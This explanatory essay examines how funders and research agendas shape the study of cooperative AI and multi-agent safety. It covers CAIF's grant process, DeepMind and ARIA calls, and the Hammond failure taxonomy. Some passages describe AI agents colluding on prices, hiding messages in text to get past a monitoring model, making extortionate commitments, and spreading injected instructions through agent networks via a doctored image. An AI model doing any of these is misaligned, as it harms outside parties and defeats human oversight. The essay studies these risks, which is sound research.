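# Do funders and research agendas shape which multi-agent AI safety problems get studied?

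## What cooperative AI is and who pays for research on it

Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems can help agents, human or artificial, achieve joint gains when their interests partly differ. A group of researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, proposed the name in 2020 for a field they hoped to unify. Since 2021 the field has had its own charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), which began with a $15 million commitment from one donor. Multi-agent safety, which overlaps with cooperative AI, is the study of harms that arise from interactions among AI systems, including systems that are safe on their own. In June 2026 CAIF joined Google DeepMind and three other bodies in offering up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety. The small number of founding papers and specialised funders raises the question of how far they determine which problems other researchers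 study.

### Two purchasing agents

Suppose a hospital and a school each use an AI agent to buy supplies, and both need air filters from the same supplier. The hospital needs 60 and the school needs 40. The supplier charges $100 a filter, or $80 on orders of 100 or more. If the agents buy separately, they spend $10,000 in total. If they cooperate and place a joint order, they save $2,000, and neither could get any of that saving alone.

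The hospital and the school are the agents' principals, meaning the people or organisations that the AI agents act for. Both principals want the joint order to go through, but every dollar of the saving that goes to the hospital is a dollar the school doesn't get. Researchers call this a mixed-motive setting, in which the agents share some interests and conflict on others. If both agents worked for the same hospital, it would keep the whole saving however they split it. They would still have to find each other and get the order right, but neither would gain by bluffing.

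If each agent holds out for $1,500 of the saving, guessing that the other will settle for $500, their claims add up to $3,000, the deal collapses, and both principals pay full price. Neither agent has malfunctioned, since each has done roughly what a tough human buyer would do for an employer. Alignment, in the usual sense, means getting a system to do what its user or developer intends, and an engineer could perfect that for both the hospital's agent and the school's without preventing this failure. More intelligence doesn't obviously fix it either. A more intelligent agent can predict the impasse, but if it can also predict that the other side would give way rather than lose the discount, it has a reason to hold out.

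The deal could also go wrong in other ways. The school's agent might overstate what it could save elsewhere, or agree to the joint order and drop out once the hospital has committed. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) associate problems of trust, deception and commitment with mixed motives, and argue that research on pure common interest needs to be complemented by work on these problems. The Cooperative AI Foundation makes a similar point about safety in its 2024 strategy, arguing that systems that are perfectly safe on their own may still contribute to harm through their interactions.

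Cooperation can also be harmful. If the two agents had been selling filters, they might have cooperated to fix prices. CAIF's strategy allows for this, and uses the word "control" rather than "encourage" when it describes learning to manage cooperation between AI systems.

Such cases are still uncommon, by the funders' own account. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 call for proposals, acknowledges that most present-day multi-agent systems are teams under a single principal, and that systems with many principals are only beginning to emerge. The funders are therefore partly betting that such systems will become more common.

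### How the field got its name

Computer scientists had studied interacting agents for decades before the term "cooperative AI" came into use. Dafoe and colleagues trace this work from simulations in the 1970s and 1980s, through research on auctions, negotiation and disaster response in the 1990s and early 2000s, to more recent studies of agents that learn to communicate and collaborate. The emphasis on mixed motives also predates the term; the computer scientist Sarit Kraus was arguing for it in 1997.

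The 2020 paper added a name, a shared vocabulary and a case for treating all this as one subject. Seven of its eight authors had a DeepMind affiliation; the eighth, Allan Dafoe, was at Oxford. They wrote that labels like "multi-agent AI" or "game theory" "don't communicate the social goal of the research". They wanted cooperation to join safety, fairness, interpretability and robustness on the list of things people work on when they want AI to be beneficial. This was a clear attempt at agenda-setting, which here means influencing which problems a field regards as worth studying, whether through money, texts, events or training. The attempt alone doesn't show that they succeeded in redirecting other researchers' attention.

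They prepared the paper for a workshop on 12 December 2020 at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. According to NeurIPS's *Workshop* (2020), Yoram Bachrach of DeepMind and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto opened the day. The panel in NeurIPS's *Discussion Panel* (2020) included researchers from DeepMind and Google, as well as Jeffrey Rosenschein of the Hebrew University and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, both veterans of the older tradition of multi-agent research at universities.

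On 4 May 2021, Dafoe and five co-authors took the argument to a general scientific audience in *Cooperative AI*, a comment in *Nature*. In a passage reprinted by The Living Library, they complained that AI research had long been "steeped in a kind of methodological individualism", meaning that it tended to study intelligent systems one at a time. Their proposed remedy included working with psychologists, lawyers, historians and economists, according to a summary by the University of Waterloo, where one of them teaches.

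The same comment announced plans for a foundation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's early website described it as a new charity with an initial $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. The argument for the field and the money for it became public together, so their effects are hard to separate.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) reported in its *Announcements* that its first major grant was $500,000 for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University. Vincent Conitzer leads the lab, which aims to develop a game theory suited to advanced autonomous agents. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, which backs CAIF, gave the lab another $3 million directly, so counting only CAIF's own grants leaves out much of what the Center has spent on the subject.

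### What the backer wants

The backer started in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had assets of around $200 million, according to *Polaris Ventures*, an entry in the effective altruism community's wiki on the EA Forum. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures, and the Cooperative AI Foundation currently lists the source of its $15 million under that name.

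The backer's public statement in 2021, which survives on an archived page of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), was three sentences long and so general that almost anyone could agree with it. The backer described its work as research on "how to improve the quality of life of future generations" and endorsed CAIF's mission of improving the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity.

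Macroscopic Ventures' recruitment notices are more revealing. In its 2025 job advert *Operations Manager*, the organisation asked for "alignment with our values: suffering-focused ethics and longtermism". Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering. Longtermism is the view that the effects of present actions on the far future matter a great deal morally. According to the advert, the 2025 budget for grants and investments combined was $30 million. In a later advert, online by April 2026, Macroscopic described a team of 14 deploying up to $100 million that year across three areas: artificial intelligence (governance, policy, welfare and cooperative AI), long-term risks from fanatical ideologies and malevolent actors, and animal welfare.

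The EA Forum entry *Macroscopic Ventures* presents cooperative AI as a way to reduce existential risks from conflict. If that is right, the funder is presumably worried mainly about threats and failed bargains between very powerful systems, and much less about small commercial losses such as missed discounts on air filters. The entry also lists early investments in Anthropic, a leading AI company, so the funder has put money into both building advanced AI and studying its dangers.

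This explains why a donor with these concerns found cooperative AI attractive before most others did, but it doesn't prove that CAIF's grants follow its backer's ethics. CAIF has its own mission, trustees and advisers, and a person with no interest in suffering-focused ethics could easily support its work.

### Who else pays

CAIF is a charity that funds only this field. General philanthropies fund many fields and tend to be much larger. Schmidt Sciences, a partner in the 2026 call, supports unconventional research across science and technology. Coefficient Giving, another general philanthropy, expects its global catastrophic risks team to direct around $1 billion in grants in 2026. That sum covers biosecurity as well as AI, so comparing it with a $10 million call gives only a rough sense of how small the field of multi-agent safety still is.

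The government agency in the joint call is the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) describes it as built to unlock scientific and technological breakthroughs.

Companies that build AI systems also support this research. Google DeepMind is a partner in the call, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supports it. In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), Google DeepMind wrote that it had spent a decade making individual models more capable, helpful and safe, and that most safety evaluations still examine models in isolation. It added, "No single lab can solve multi-agent safety alone." That is a sensible reason to pay outsiders, but a company that expects millions of agents to trade with one another also has a commercial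 interest in those agents being trustworthy. Companies sometimes pool their money. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients of more than $5 million from a fund run by the AI industry's own safety body, for work on subjects such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and the evaluation of agents.

### From call to award

A call for proposals is a funder's public invitation to apply for money, with rules on what is eligible. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) describes a fairly typical one in *Research Grants 2025*. Applicants had to fit at least one of CAIF's listed research areas and send a pre-proposal of up to two pages with an estimated budget and project length. Internal and external reviewers then helped CAIF choose a small number of applicants to write a full proposal. Those applicants received detailed comments and could reply and revise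 before the final decision, which CAIF expected to make about four months after the January deadline. Past grants ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median of about £150,000.

Before funders judge a proposal's quality, they check whether it is in scope, meaning on a topic they will consider at all. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) generally won't consider work on aligning one artificial agent with one human principal, however good the proposal is. Cecilia Elena Tilli, then CAIF's associate director for research and grants, reported in *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* that a large majority of the proposals it received in 2024 were out of scope.

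CAIF has also changed who makes its funding recommendations. In 2024 outside advisers sat on the committee that made the final recommendations to CAIF's trustees, partly to avoid leaving the power with very few people. Tilli found that the advisers had more pressing jobs, the membership shifted from round to round, and nobody was directly accountable for the results. For 2025 CAIF gained consistency but gave up some outside control by moving the recommendations to its own staff, with advisers reviewing both the shortlist and the final choices.

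The 2026 joint call is larger, and Schmidt Sciences runs it on behalf of the partners. Applicants could request up to $300,000 for exploratory work, or between $300,000 and $1 million for more ambitious work, over one or two years. For-profit companies could take part but not lead, and independent researchers needed a nonprofit to manage the award. The partner funding a project may attach its own conditions. Schmidt Sciences normally pays in one-year instalments, and each later instalment depends on progress, so a funder can still influence a project after making the award. Applications closed on 8 August 2026, with decisions due in the autumn. In late November, CAIF's website listed the fund as closed but did not name any recipients.

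Smaller funders can move faster. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit with its own programme on multi-agent security, reviews applications every quarter. According to its *Request for Proposals*, staff read applications first, technical advisers look at the strong ones, and the institute aims to decide within eight weeks.

Funders also support people directly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers students $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, but no tuition or living stipend, so they need some other income. Fellows can apply to extend each year as long as their research stays focused on cooperative AI, which gives them a small, recurring reason not to change topics.

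### Influence, concentration and choice

Funders' influence on research is their counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. If the same people would have worked on the same game theory even if nobody had paid for Conitzer's lab, that effect is small, however many papers acknowledge the funders.

Macroscopic funded the lab and also the foundation that funded the lab, so whatever influence funders have here looks concentrated. We can't tell from this whether the money changed anyone's plans.

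Choosing which problems to fund is a question of merit, such as whether bargaining failures between agents with different owners deserve the next million dollars more than work on aligning single systems. A tiny group of funders could choose correctly, and a broad, open process would not guarantee the right choice.

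## Research agendas and what each counts as the problem

A research agenda names a field's problems and argues that people should work on them. A literature survey reports what researchers have already done. A taxonomy sorts things into categories, such as the ways AI agents fail, but needn't recommend working on any of them. A funder's priority list sets out what the funder will pay for, and it affects researchers whether or not it persuades them, because they need the money.

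The main texts on multi-agent safety mix these forms. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy that also serves as an agenda, because it includes promising research directions for every category. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) describe 29 research directions and explicitly decline to rank them. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026), part of a £49.8 million programme, is much closer to a priority list, since ARIA names the parts of the work it expects to concentrate on.

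Critch and Krueger give twelve research directions for the case of one person using one AI system, and only four for the case of many people using many systems. This split is little evidence of a preference, because they disclaim any order of priority, whereas the same split in a funder's budget would clearly show one.

### The agendas of 2020

In 2020 Jesse Clifton wrote a research agenda on conflict and bargaining failure for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. It considers these problems in the context of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Hammond and colleagues, who include Clifton, write that the agenda prioritises promising research directions over explaining the risks behind them.

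Private information is one reason very capable agents can fail to strike a deal that suits them both. Suppose a seller's agent has a machine it has no other use for, and the most a buyer's agent would pay for it is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $2,000. Only the buyer knows this amount. If the seller makes one final offer at price p, the chance of a sale is 1 − p/2,000, so the seller earns p(1 − p/2,000) on average. This is highest when p is $1,000. The buyer turns that price down half the time, even though there is nearly always a price that would leave both better off. The buyer can't fix this by announcing a low figure, because every buyer would do the same.

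Hammond and colleagues cite a 1983 result by the economists Myerson and Satterthwaite, who showed that nobody can guarantee an efficient trade between a buyer and a seller with this kind of private information. As with the air filters, smarter agents won't necessarily avoid the failure. Binding promises can help, but being able to make them also helps extortionists. A ransomware gang, for example, makes more money if its victims believe it will restore their files once they pay.

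Critch and Krueger start from a different worry, human extinction, and ask how researchers could steer AI development away from it. They organise their answer by whether one or several people delegate a task, and whether they delegate it to one or several AI systems. For each arrangement, they look for ways to help people understand the systems, instruct them, and regain control when instruction fails.

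Their case for looking beyond one person and one system rests on what they call the multiplicity thesis. Suppose a developer builds a powerful system that reliably does what its owner wants. Outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its makers may disagree about how to use it. The company will also have a reason to sell copies, and rivals will imitate it. A safety method designed for one owner and one machine would soon have to work for many owners and many machines.

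Critch and Krueger argue that it's wise to work out technical solutions before the world is unstable enough to need them. As evidence that people might solve these problems when the time comes, they mention the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed only 14 years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer. As evidence against this, they mention the First World War, in which commanders' tactics lagged far behind their weapons, and the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices collapsed within minutes as competing firms' algorithms traded with one another. They don't try to settle which precedent is the better guide, and preparing early is reasonable for someone who is unsure.

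The paper focuses on extinction, which keeps its scope manageable but leaves out catastrophes that people would survive, along with most other social harms. It also avoids the question of what it would mean for AI to benefit humanity, on the grounds that people can more easily agree that extinction is bad.

Later that year, Dafoe and colleagues made cooperation their central problem, a more hopeful subject. They group the abilities it needs under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Suppose self-driving car A is trying to cross several lanes of heavy traffic, and car B could make room. B has to understand what A is trying to do, or A has to communicate it. B may still not let A in unless A can commit to moving on, since A might otherwise stay in B's lane. An institution, such as a well-designed congestion charge, could improve traffic for everyone.

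They leave most of alignment to other researchers. They describe it as a "vertical" problem, in which a person has authority over a machine, and cooperative AI as mainly about "horizontal" problems among several principals whose wishes all count. They therefore take agents' basic preferences as given. They also wanted to move away from zero-sum games such as chess and Go, in which the players have nothing to cooperate about.

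### The Hammond taxonomy

By 2025 the emphasis had moved from the abilities agents should have to how groups of agents fail. Hammond and colleagues derive three failure modes by asking whether we want the agents to cooperate and how closely their goals align.

When we want agents to cooperate and they share a goal, the failure is miscoordination. In an experiment for the report, the researchers trained one model on US driving rules, under which drivers pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

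Conflict is the failure that occurs when we want agents to cooperate but their goals differ. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome of a mixed-motive setting in which someone could have been better off without making anyone else worse off. This includes war, but also the hospital's agent and the school's agent failing to agree on a joint order of air filters, though neither is hostile. They cite an experiment in which language models shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models tested kept their resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

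When we want agents to compete, the failure is cooperation, known as collusion. Language models can hide messages in innocent-looking text to get them past another model monitoring the conversation. GPT-4 managed this 26% of the time in one study. All of these experiments used models that are now several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the categories of failure don't depend on these percentages.

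The distinction helps predict which problems will last. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. Conflict and collusion could get worse, since more capable agents may also be better at pursuing their own side's interests.

The taxonomy also lists seven risk factors, mechanisms that can produce these failures. Most can operate whether or not the agents share a goal.

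| Risk factor | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something relevant that another doesn't | A buyer can't trust the seller's description of a used car and walks away from a sound one |
| Network effects | A small change in some agents or links alters the behaviour of the whole network | After a language model had rewritten news articles eight times, correct answers to factual questions about them fell from about 96% to under 60% |
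| Selection pressures | Training, or the choices of users and developers, favours agents with harmful traits | In a game where later agents inherited successful strategies, cooperation among GPT-4 agents began at around 70% and declined |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops or unpredictable swings | Trading algorithms contributed to the 2010 flash crash, in which the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes |
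| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or they bind themselves to dangerous ones | The Soviet Union built an automated system to guarantee nuclear retaliation if its leaders were incapacitated, with little chance of calling it off |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has | Separate tools for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals could together design a dangerous compound |
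| Multi-agent security | Interaction between agents creates new openings for attack | One doctored image can spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents |

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. For example, they list the doctored image under both network effects and security. Anyone who sorts research projects by this scheme therefore has to decide whether to count a project in more than one category.

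They exclude any risk that would arise in much the same way with a single AI system, which rules out alignment as usually understood. They also say almost nothing about the benefits of multi-agent systems, such as spreading the gains from AI more widely, and write mainly from a technical point of view.

### Agendas for building infrastructure

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, focuses more on designing the environments where agents will interact than on classifying failures. Its central problem is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may arrive without any single system having it. For example, to produce a financial report, one agent might plan the work, another search for company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse them. The group can then do something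 no member could do alone. With enough agents and enough kinds of skill, the group might count as generally intelligent, a possibility the paper calls patchwork AGI.

They think economic incentives favor this, because the best model is too expensive for most jobs and businesses will often choose a cheap specialized model instead. They also worry that nobody would notice the moment of arrival. A developer can test a single model for dangerous abilities, but a network assembled by thousands of customers has no obvious owner to test it.

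Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence, mainly the design of the market in which agents trade. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and automatic brakes would slow trading when activity became erratic. Agents that cluttered shared databases with repetitive material would pay a fee. The other three layers are minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and outside regulation, including liability and insurance. Tomašev and colleagues leave a full review of alignment and robustness in single agents to the existing literature.

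They concede that a market sealed off from the rest of the world would be safe but of little economic use, and that every channel that makes it useful could also let something dangerous out. A central body would also have to run the identity registry and the emergency brakes, and whoever captured that body could switch the safeguards off. A reader could accept the account of patchwork AGI and still doubt that this remedy would work.

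ARIA's Scaling Trust programme also concerns infrastructure, though it starts from what agents' users want. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, the 2026 joint call, summarises ARIA's programme thesis as arguing that if agents could enter into contracts securely, at scale and without intermediaries, this could preserve pluralism and enable new forms of coordination.

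ARIA breaks the engineering problem into four components. In the air-filter example, say the hospital is willing to tell the school how many filters it needs but wants to keep its budget secret. A requirement-gathering tool would turn this informal preference into a precise security policy. A negotiation tool would combine the hospital's policy with the school's into one that both accept. A "security reasoner" would design and implement a protocol, perhaps a cryptographic one, that lets the agents compare orders without revealing budgets. A reporting tool would then give both principals a short, convincing account of what the agents did. ARIA expects to put most of its effort into negotiation and the security reasoner.

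ARIA also plans an "Arena" with an initial prize pool of £8 million. Agents from around the world will attempt tasks together there while hostile agents try to make them break their security policies. ARIA will score agents on how well they complete the task and follow those policies. All of this protects the parties to a deal, but none of the four components is designed to protect people outside it.

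### Pricing agents under each agenda

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each uses an algorithm that sets prices to maximise long-run profit. While both charge a high price, each earns €500 a day. A station that undercuts the other earns €800 for one day, until its rival matches the cut and both earn €200. Undercutting therefore gains €300 once and loses €300 on every later day of the price war. An algorithm that has tried both strategies will tend to keep its price high. The result is what economists call tacit collusion, in which drivers pay more even though neither owner asked for a cartel and the algorithms never exchanged a message.

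Something like this collusion may have happened among German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. In a study reported by Hammond and colleagues, Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 9% in markets with more than one station, and by 28% in markets with exactly two. Higher margins alone wouldn't prove collusion, since an algorithm might just be better at estimating what drivers will pay. But collusion better explains the much larger rise in two-station markets, because two sellers can avoid a price war more easily than five can.

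Hammond and colleagues classify the case as collusion, and list selection pressures and emergent agency as contributing factors. This leads to research on how to detect and disrupt collusion between learning agents. They mention one study in which a coarser set of permitted prices made collusion harder. But whether a high price belongs in this category depends on how it arose. In 2011, two simple bots on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. A sensible cartel would not choose a price that high, so "destabilising dynamics" describes the episode better.

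Tomašev and colleagues treat the same behaviour mostly as a sign of missing infrastructure. They discuss it under reputation and trust in their market design, and propose searching transaction records for suspicious patterns and requiring agents to pay deposits that they forfeit if they misbehave. A researcher who took up this version of the problem would build monitoring and escrow systems, and might never study how a pricing algorithm learns. Tacit collusion would be a severe test of such systems, because agents can keep prices high without dealing with each other directly.

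Dafoe and colleagues mention algorithmic pricing only briefly, in a discussion of their programme's possible downsides, where they note that it may increase collusion even without explicit communication. This follows from how they define their subject. Cooperative AI is supposed to help agents find ways to improve their joint welfare, and the two stations have done that at the expense of people outside the group. For such cases, Dafoe and colleagues hypothesise that large and widely shared gains in cooperative ability tend to do more good than harm overall, mainly because cooperation benefits the cooperators directly, while harm to outsiders is a second-order effect. In a petrol market the outsiders are all the customers, so the hypothesis depends heavily on the condition that the gains are widely shared.

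The case fits the other texts even less well. Clifton's agenda treats bargaining failure as the central problem, and by that standard the petrol stations have succeeded. In Critch and Krueger's scheme they are an example of several principals delegating to several systems, but the scheme is concerned with extinction, and overpriced petrol is a far smaller harm. The case would interest Critch and Krueger mainly as a minor precursor to something worse, and they do worry that cooperating AI systems might one day be able to bargain collectively with governments. Colluding agents could do very well on ARIA's two scores for the Arena, since they serve their users and needn't leak anybody's secrets.

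All six texts could describe the petrol stations accurately and still lead researchers to do different work. An economist, a cryptographer and a machine learning specialist would each find a version of the problem that suited their skills, and a funder who adopted only one of the texts would get applications mostly from one of those fields.

### Whether naming a problem gets it studied

Dafoe and colleagues argue that a research field is a bet about which conversations will be useful. If people in economics, law and computer science are working on parts of the same problem without talking to each other, a good name for the field could change what they work on before anyone offers them funding.

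They had some evidence of a gap. They used keywords to sort multi-agent papers by subject and looked at who cited them. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, around 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on pure conflict, such as chess. The figure was 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. They call the sorting rough, and evidence of a gap in 2020 doesn't show whether naming the gap helped to close it. They also observed that researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning were already turning to cooperative games such as Hanabi, a card game in which all the players win or lose together. If cooperative work grew after 2020, at least some of that growth would probably have happened anyway.

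A sceptic could argue that agendas mostly record what their authors already work on, and there is plenty of evidence for this in the texts. Dafoe and colleagues admit to "a heavy bias towards multi-agent research" in their review of earlier work and attribute it to their own backgrounds. One of Critch and Krueger's 29 directions concerns agents that can read each other's source code, and draws on a result Critch had published the year before. Critch and Krueger also expect researchers to pursue many of the directions for reasons unrelated to extinction. Tomašev and colleagues build on a design for agent economies from another paper by Tomašev and co-authors. Pricing agents also fit the pattern, because economists and lawyers were writing about algorithmic collusion before any of these six texts appeared.

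But this only explains how problems get onto the list. Authors who describe their own work can still draw other people into it. Tomašev and colleagues hope for this, and present their paper as a call to action that should help direct safety researchers' attention.

A fair test would need a problem that almost nobody was working on when the text appeared. Emergent agency comes closest, since it is the only risk factor for which Hammond and colleagues have no case study, and they know of no example among advanced AI agents. If research on it develops in the next few years and uses their terms, the sceptic will find it hard to argue that they were only recording existing work. Collusion between language-model agents would be a weaker test, because they could already cite a handful of papers on it.

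Even a clear rise in work on emergent agency wouldn't show that naming the problem was alone responsible. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners cite the Hammond, DeepMind and ARIA texts as the inspiration for their 2026 call, so a researcher who takes up the topic now may have been persuaded by the texts or attracted by the grants. To separate the two, we would have to study researchers who changed topic before the funding was available or who never applied for it. Until someone does, the claim that naming a problem is enough to redirect research remains plausible but unproven.

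## How the Cooperative AI Foundation sets its priorities

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) tries to influence which problems people study through persuasion as well as funding. Its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) describes plans to contribute to "setting an agenda for the field" through CAIF's own research, and to bring the field's leaders together to agree on the field's priority questions.

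### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

The Cooperative AI Foundation follows other philanthropic organisations in judging possible work by its importance, neglectedness and tractability. The foundation considers research important if it is likely to contribute to the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for everyone's benefit, neglected if it probably won't happen otherwise, and tractable if researchers are especially likely to make progress on it.

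Like academics, CAIF cares about tractability and means much the same thing by it, but it uses "importance" differently. CAIF wouldn't give top priority to a theorem that settled a 20-year argument among game theorists unless the theorem was also likely to help people build more cooperative AI systems.

Choosing problems for their neglectedness is further from academic habits. When several research groups compete to solve the same problem, academics often see this as a sign that the problem matters, and the first group to solve it gets the credit. CAIF prefers to spend its money elsewhere in such cases, since somebody will probably solve the problem anyway.

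Suppose a popular project would produce 100 units of benefit and has a 90% chance of going ahead without CAIF, while an obscure project would produce only 30 units but has a 10% chance. If a grant makes either project certain to happen, funding the popular one adds 10 units on average (100 × 0.1), and funding the obscure one adds 27 (30 × 0.9). By this reasoning, CAIF should fund the obscure project, even if every academic would rather have done the popular one.

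The calculation depends heavily on the 90% and the 10%, which nobody can observe. The Cooperative AI Foundation admits that neglectedness is often hard to evaluate and uses commercial value as a rough guide. If a project could lead to patents or profitable results, the foundation assumes that someone else will typically pay for it.

Reviewers for the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) apply its *Assessment Criteria*, which are impact, tractability, neglectedness, risk and cost-effectiveness. Tractability covers the team as well as the problem, so a promising question would score badly if the team were poorly suited to it. Impact means importance to society, and CAIF notes in its *Proposal Writing Guidelines* that reviewers of otherwise well-written proposals often can't see why the project would matter.

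These criteria can conflict. Very few researchers study the group-level goals and abilities known as emergent agency, so the topic is neglected, but they may be avoiding it because they don't know how to make progress. CAIF includes emergent goals in its research area *Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties*, and warns applicants there that learning anything informative about advanced systems will be hard. It attaches no weights to the five criteria, so reviewers have to decide how much difficulty to accept in a neglected topic.

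CAIF acknowledges that curiosity drives much great research, and that people often can't predict which directions will matter most. But its five criteria don't include curiosity or serendipity, so an applicant with a fascinating idea and no clear path to impact is unlikely to be funded.

### Differential progress

The risk criterion reflects a worry about the Cooperative AI Foundation's own mission, because skills that help agents cooperate can also help them do harm. The foundation gives the example of commitment, which can make both promises and threats believable.

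For example, a supplier's agent might ask a buyer's agent for $60 now in return for parts on Friday. The parts cost the supplier $40 and are worth $100 to the buyer. Once paid, the supplier would gain more by sending nothing. The buyer's agent foresees this and refuses, so both sides miss out on a profitable trade. If the supplier's agent can bind itself to deliver, the trade goes ahead, and the supplier gains $20 and the buyer $40.

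The same agent could also demand $60 for not leaking the buyer's confidential price list. A leak would cost the buyer $100 and the supplier $10 in legal fees. If the supplier has no way to commit to leaking, the threat is a bluff, because carrying it out after the buyer refuses would only lose the supplier $10. But if the supplier's agent can bind itself in advance to leak the list unless it receives the money, the buyer does better to pay. In both cases the supplier gains by committing to something it would rather not do when the time comes, and the same software could make both commitments possible.

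CAIF responds by supporting differential progress, which means advancing beneficial capabilities faster than those that people can also use for harm. In this example, a developer might build a system that binds agents only to contracts that both sides have signed. The supplier could still promise to deliver, and the buyer would never sign the threat. But the supplier's agent could sign a separate contract with an accomplice, promising to pay them $1,000 if the buyer refuses and the list stays secret. Leaking the list would then cost the supplier less than keeping it secret, so the threat would be believable again.

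It's unclear how far the good uses of cooperation-relevant skills can be separated from the bad ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) treats this as an open question, and in *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities (High Priority)* it offers to fund theory and experiments on it. It has also funded Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University to measure coercive capabilities in AI systems. Some of these capabilities also make commitments more credible.

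CAIF requires every applicant to make clear that their project's overall effect on society would be positive, but it also funds research into whether anyone can meet that standard. This is awkward, but funding better commitment devices without considering threats at all would be worse.

The rule matters a lot for opponent shaping, a technique in which an agent acts to influence what other agents learn. The agent could reward its partners until they learn to cooperate, or punish them until they learn to give in. In *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*, CAIF describes the technique as potentially dual-use and refuses to fund work whose contribution to downside risks outweighs its benefits.

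### The 2024 round

The Cooperative AI Foundation made its 2024 call as broad as it could within cooperative AI. It received just over 350 applications across four deadlines and funded three of them, less than 1%, for a total of £657,000. It also asked for revisions to two more projects, which together would cost about £170,000.

The Cooperative AI Foundation had budgeted more than twice what it awarded, so its budget must have been over £1.3 million. It also ended the year with £2.7 million in reserve, well above the minimum of about £150,000 set by its own policy.

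The large majority of proposals were out of scope, and many of the others didn't match CAIF's priorities. CAIF accepted three proposals, one after a revision and two with conditions.

CAIF blamed itself for failing to explain what cooperative AI is and which work it most wanted. To help applicants, it had sent detailed comments to many of those it rejected, but some took any comment as encouragement and resubmitted proposals that had almost no chance. CAIF had encouraged several others to improve proposals it thought promising, but they never resubmitted.

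Reviewers spent a lot of time on weak proposals because CAIF's policy was to pass doubtful ones on to the next stage. CAIF had to hire extra reviewers as contractors, and from the third deadline it added a second committee stage to check the early rejections. Each committee stage delayed decisions by about a week.

Poor communication probably explains much of this, but there may also have been too few established researchers with a suitable project ready. CAIF's first PhD fellowship gives some support to the second explanation. It attracted 150 applications, and CAIF initially judged about 45 of them (30%) to be relevant and of high quality. It had 16 places, so it turned away most of these applicants in the same year that it couldn't find enough research projects to fund. A young field might well have many people who want to enter it but few who are ready to lead a £200,000 project.

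### The rules of the 2025 call

For 2025, CAIF replaced its inclusive scope with a list of research areas. Its own pages describe six areas, and a Caltech summary adds multi-agent security.

| Research area | Work CAIF wanted | A limit it set |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation-relevant capabilities (high priority) | Ways to measure what AI systems can do that affects cooperation | Studies of how a capability arises must aim for general conclusions about causes |
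| Cooperation-relevant propensities (high priority) | Ways to measure what AI systems tend to do, such as retaliate | Researchers must consider whether other agents could exploit a cooperative one |
| Incentives among AI agents | Contracts, sanctions and norms that lead selfish agents to cooperate | Auctions are not a priority |
| AI for human cooperation | Tools for negotiation, collective decisions and designing institutions | Most uses of chatbots and text summaries don't qualify |
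| Dynamic networks of agents | Research on instability, shared weaknesses and emergent goals | Results should apply to large systems of advanced agents |
| Information and transparency | Ways for agents to reveal and verify private information | General work on secure communication doesn't qualify |

CAIF also set rules that apply across the areas. It believes that the most important failures of cooperation happen between agents with different objectives. It states in its *Technical and Methodological Guidelines* that it does not expect to fund work on agents that all have the same objective. It also expects to reject any project that relies on agents sharing rewards or on someone controlling how every agent is trained. A warehouse company can control the rewards and training of all its own robots, but nobody controls them for both a hospital's purchasing agent and a school's.

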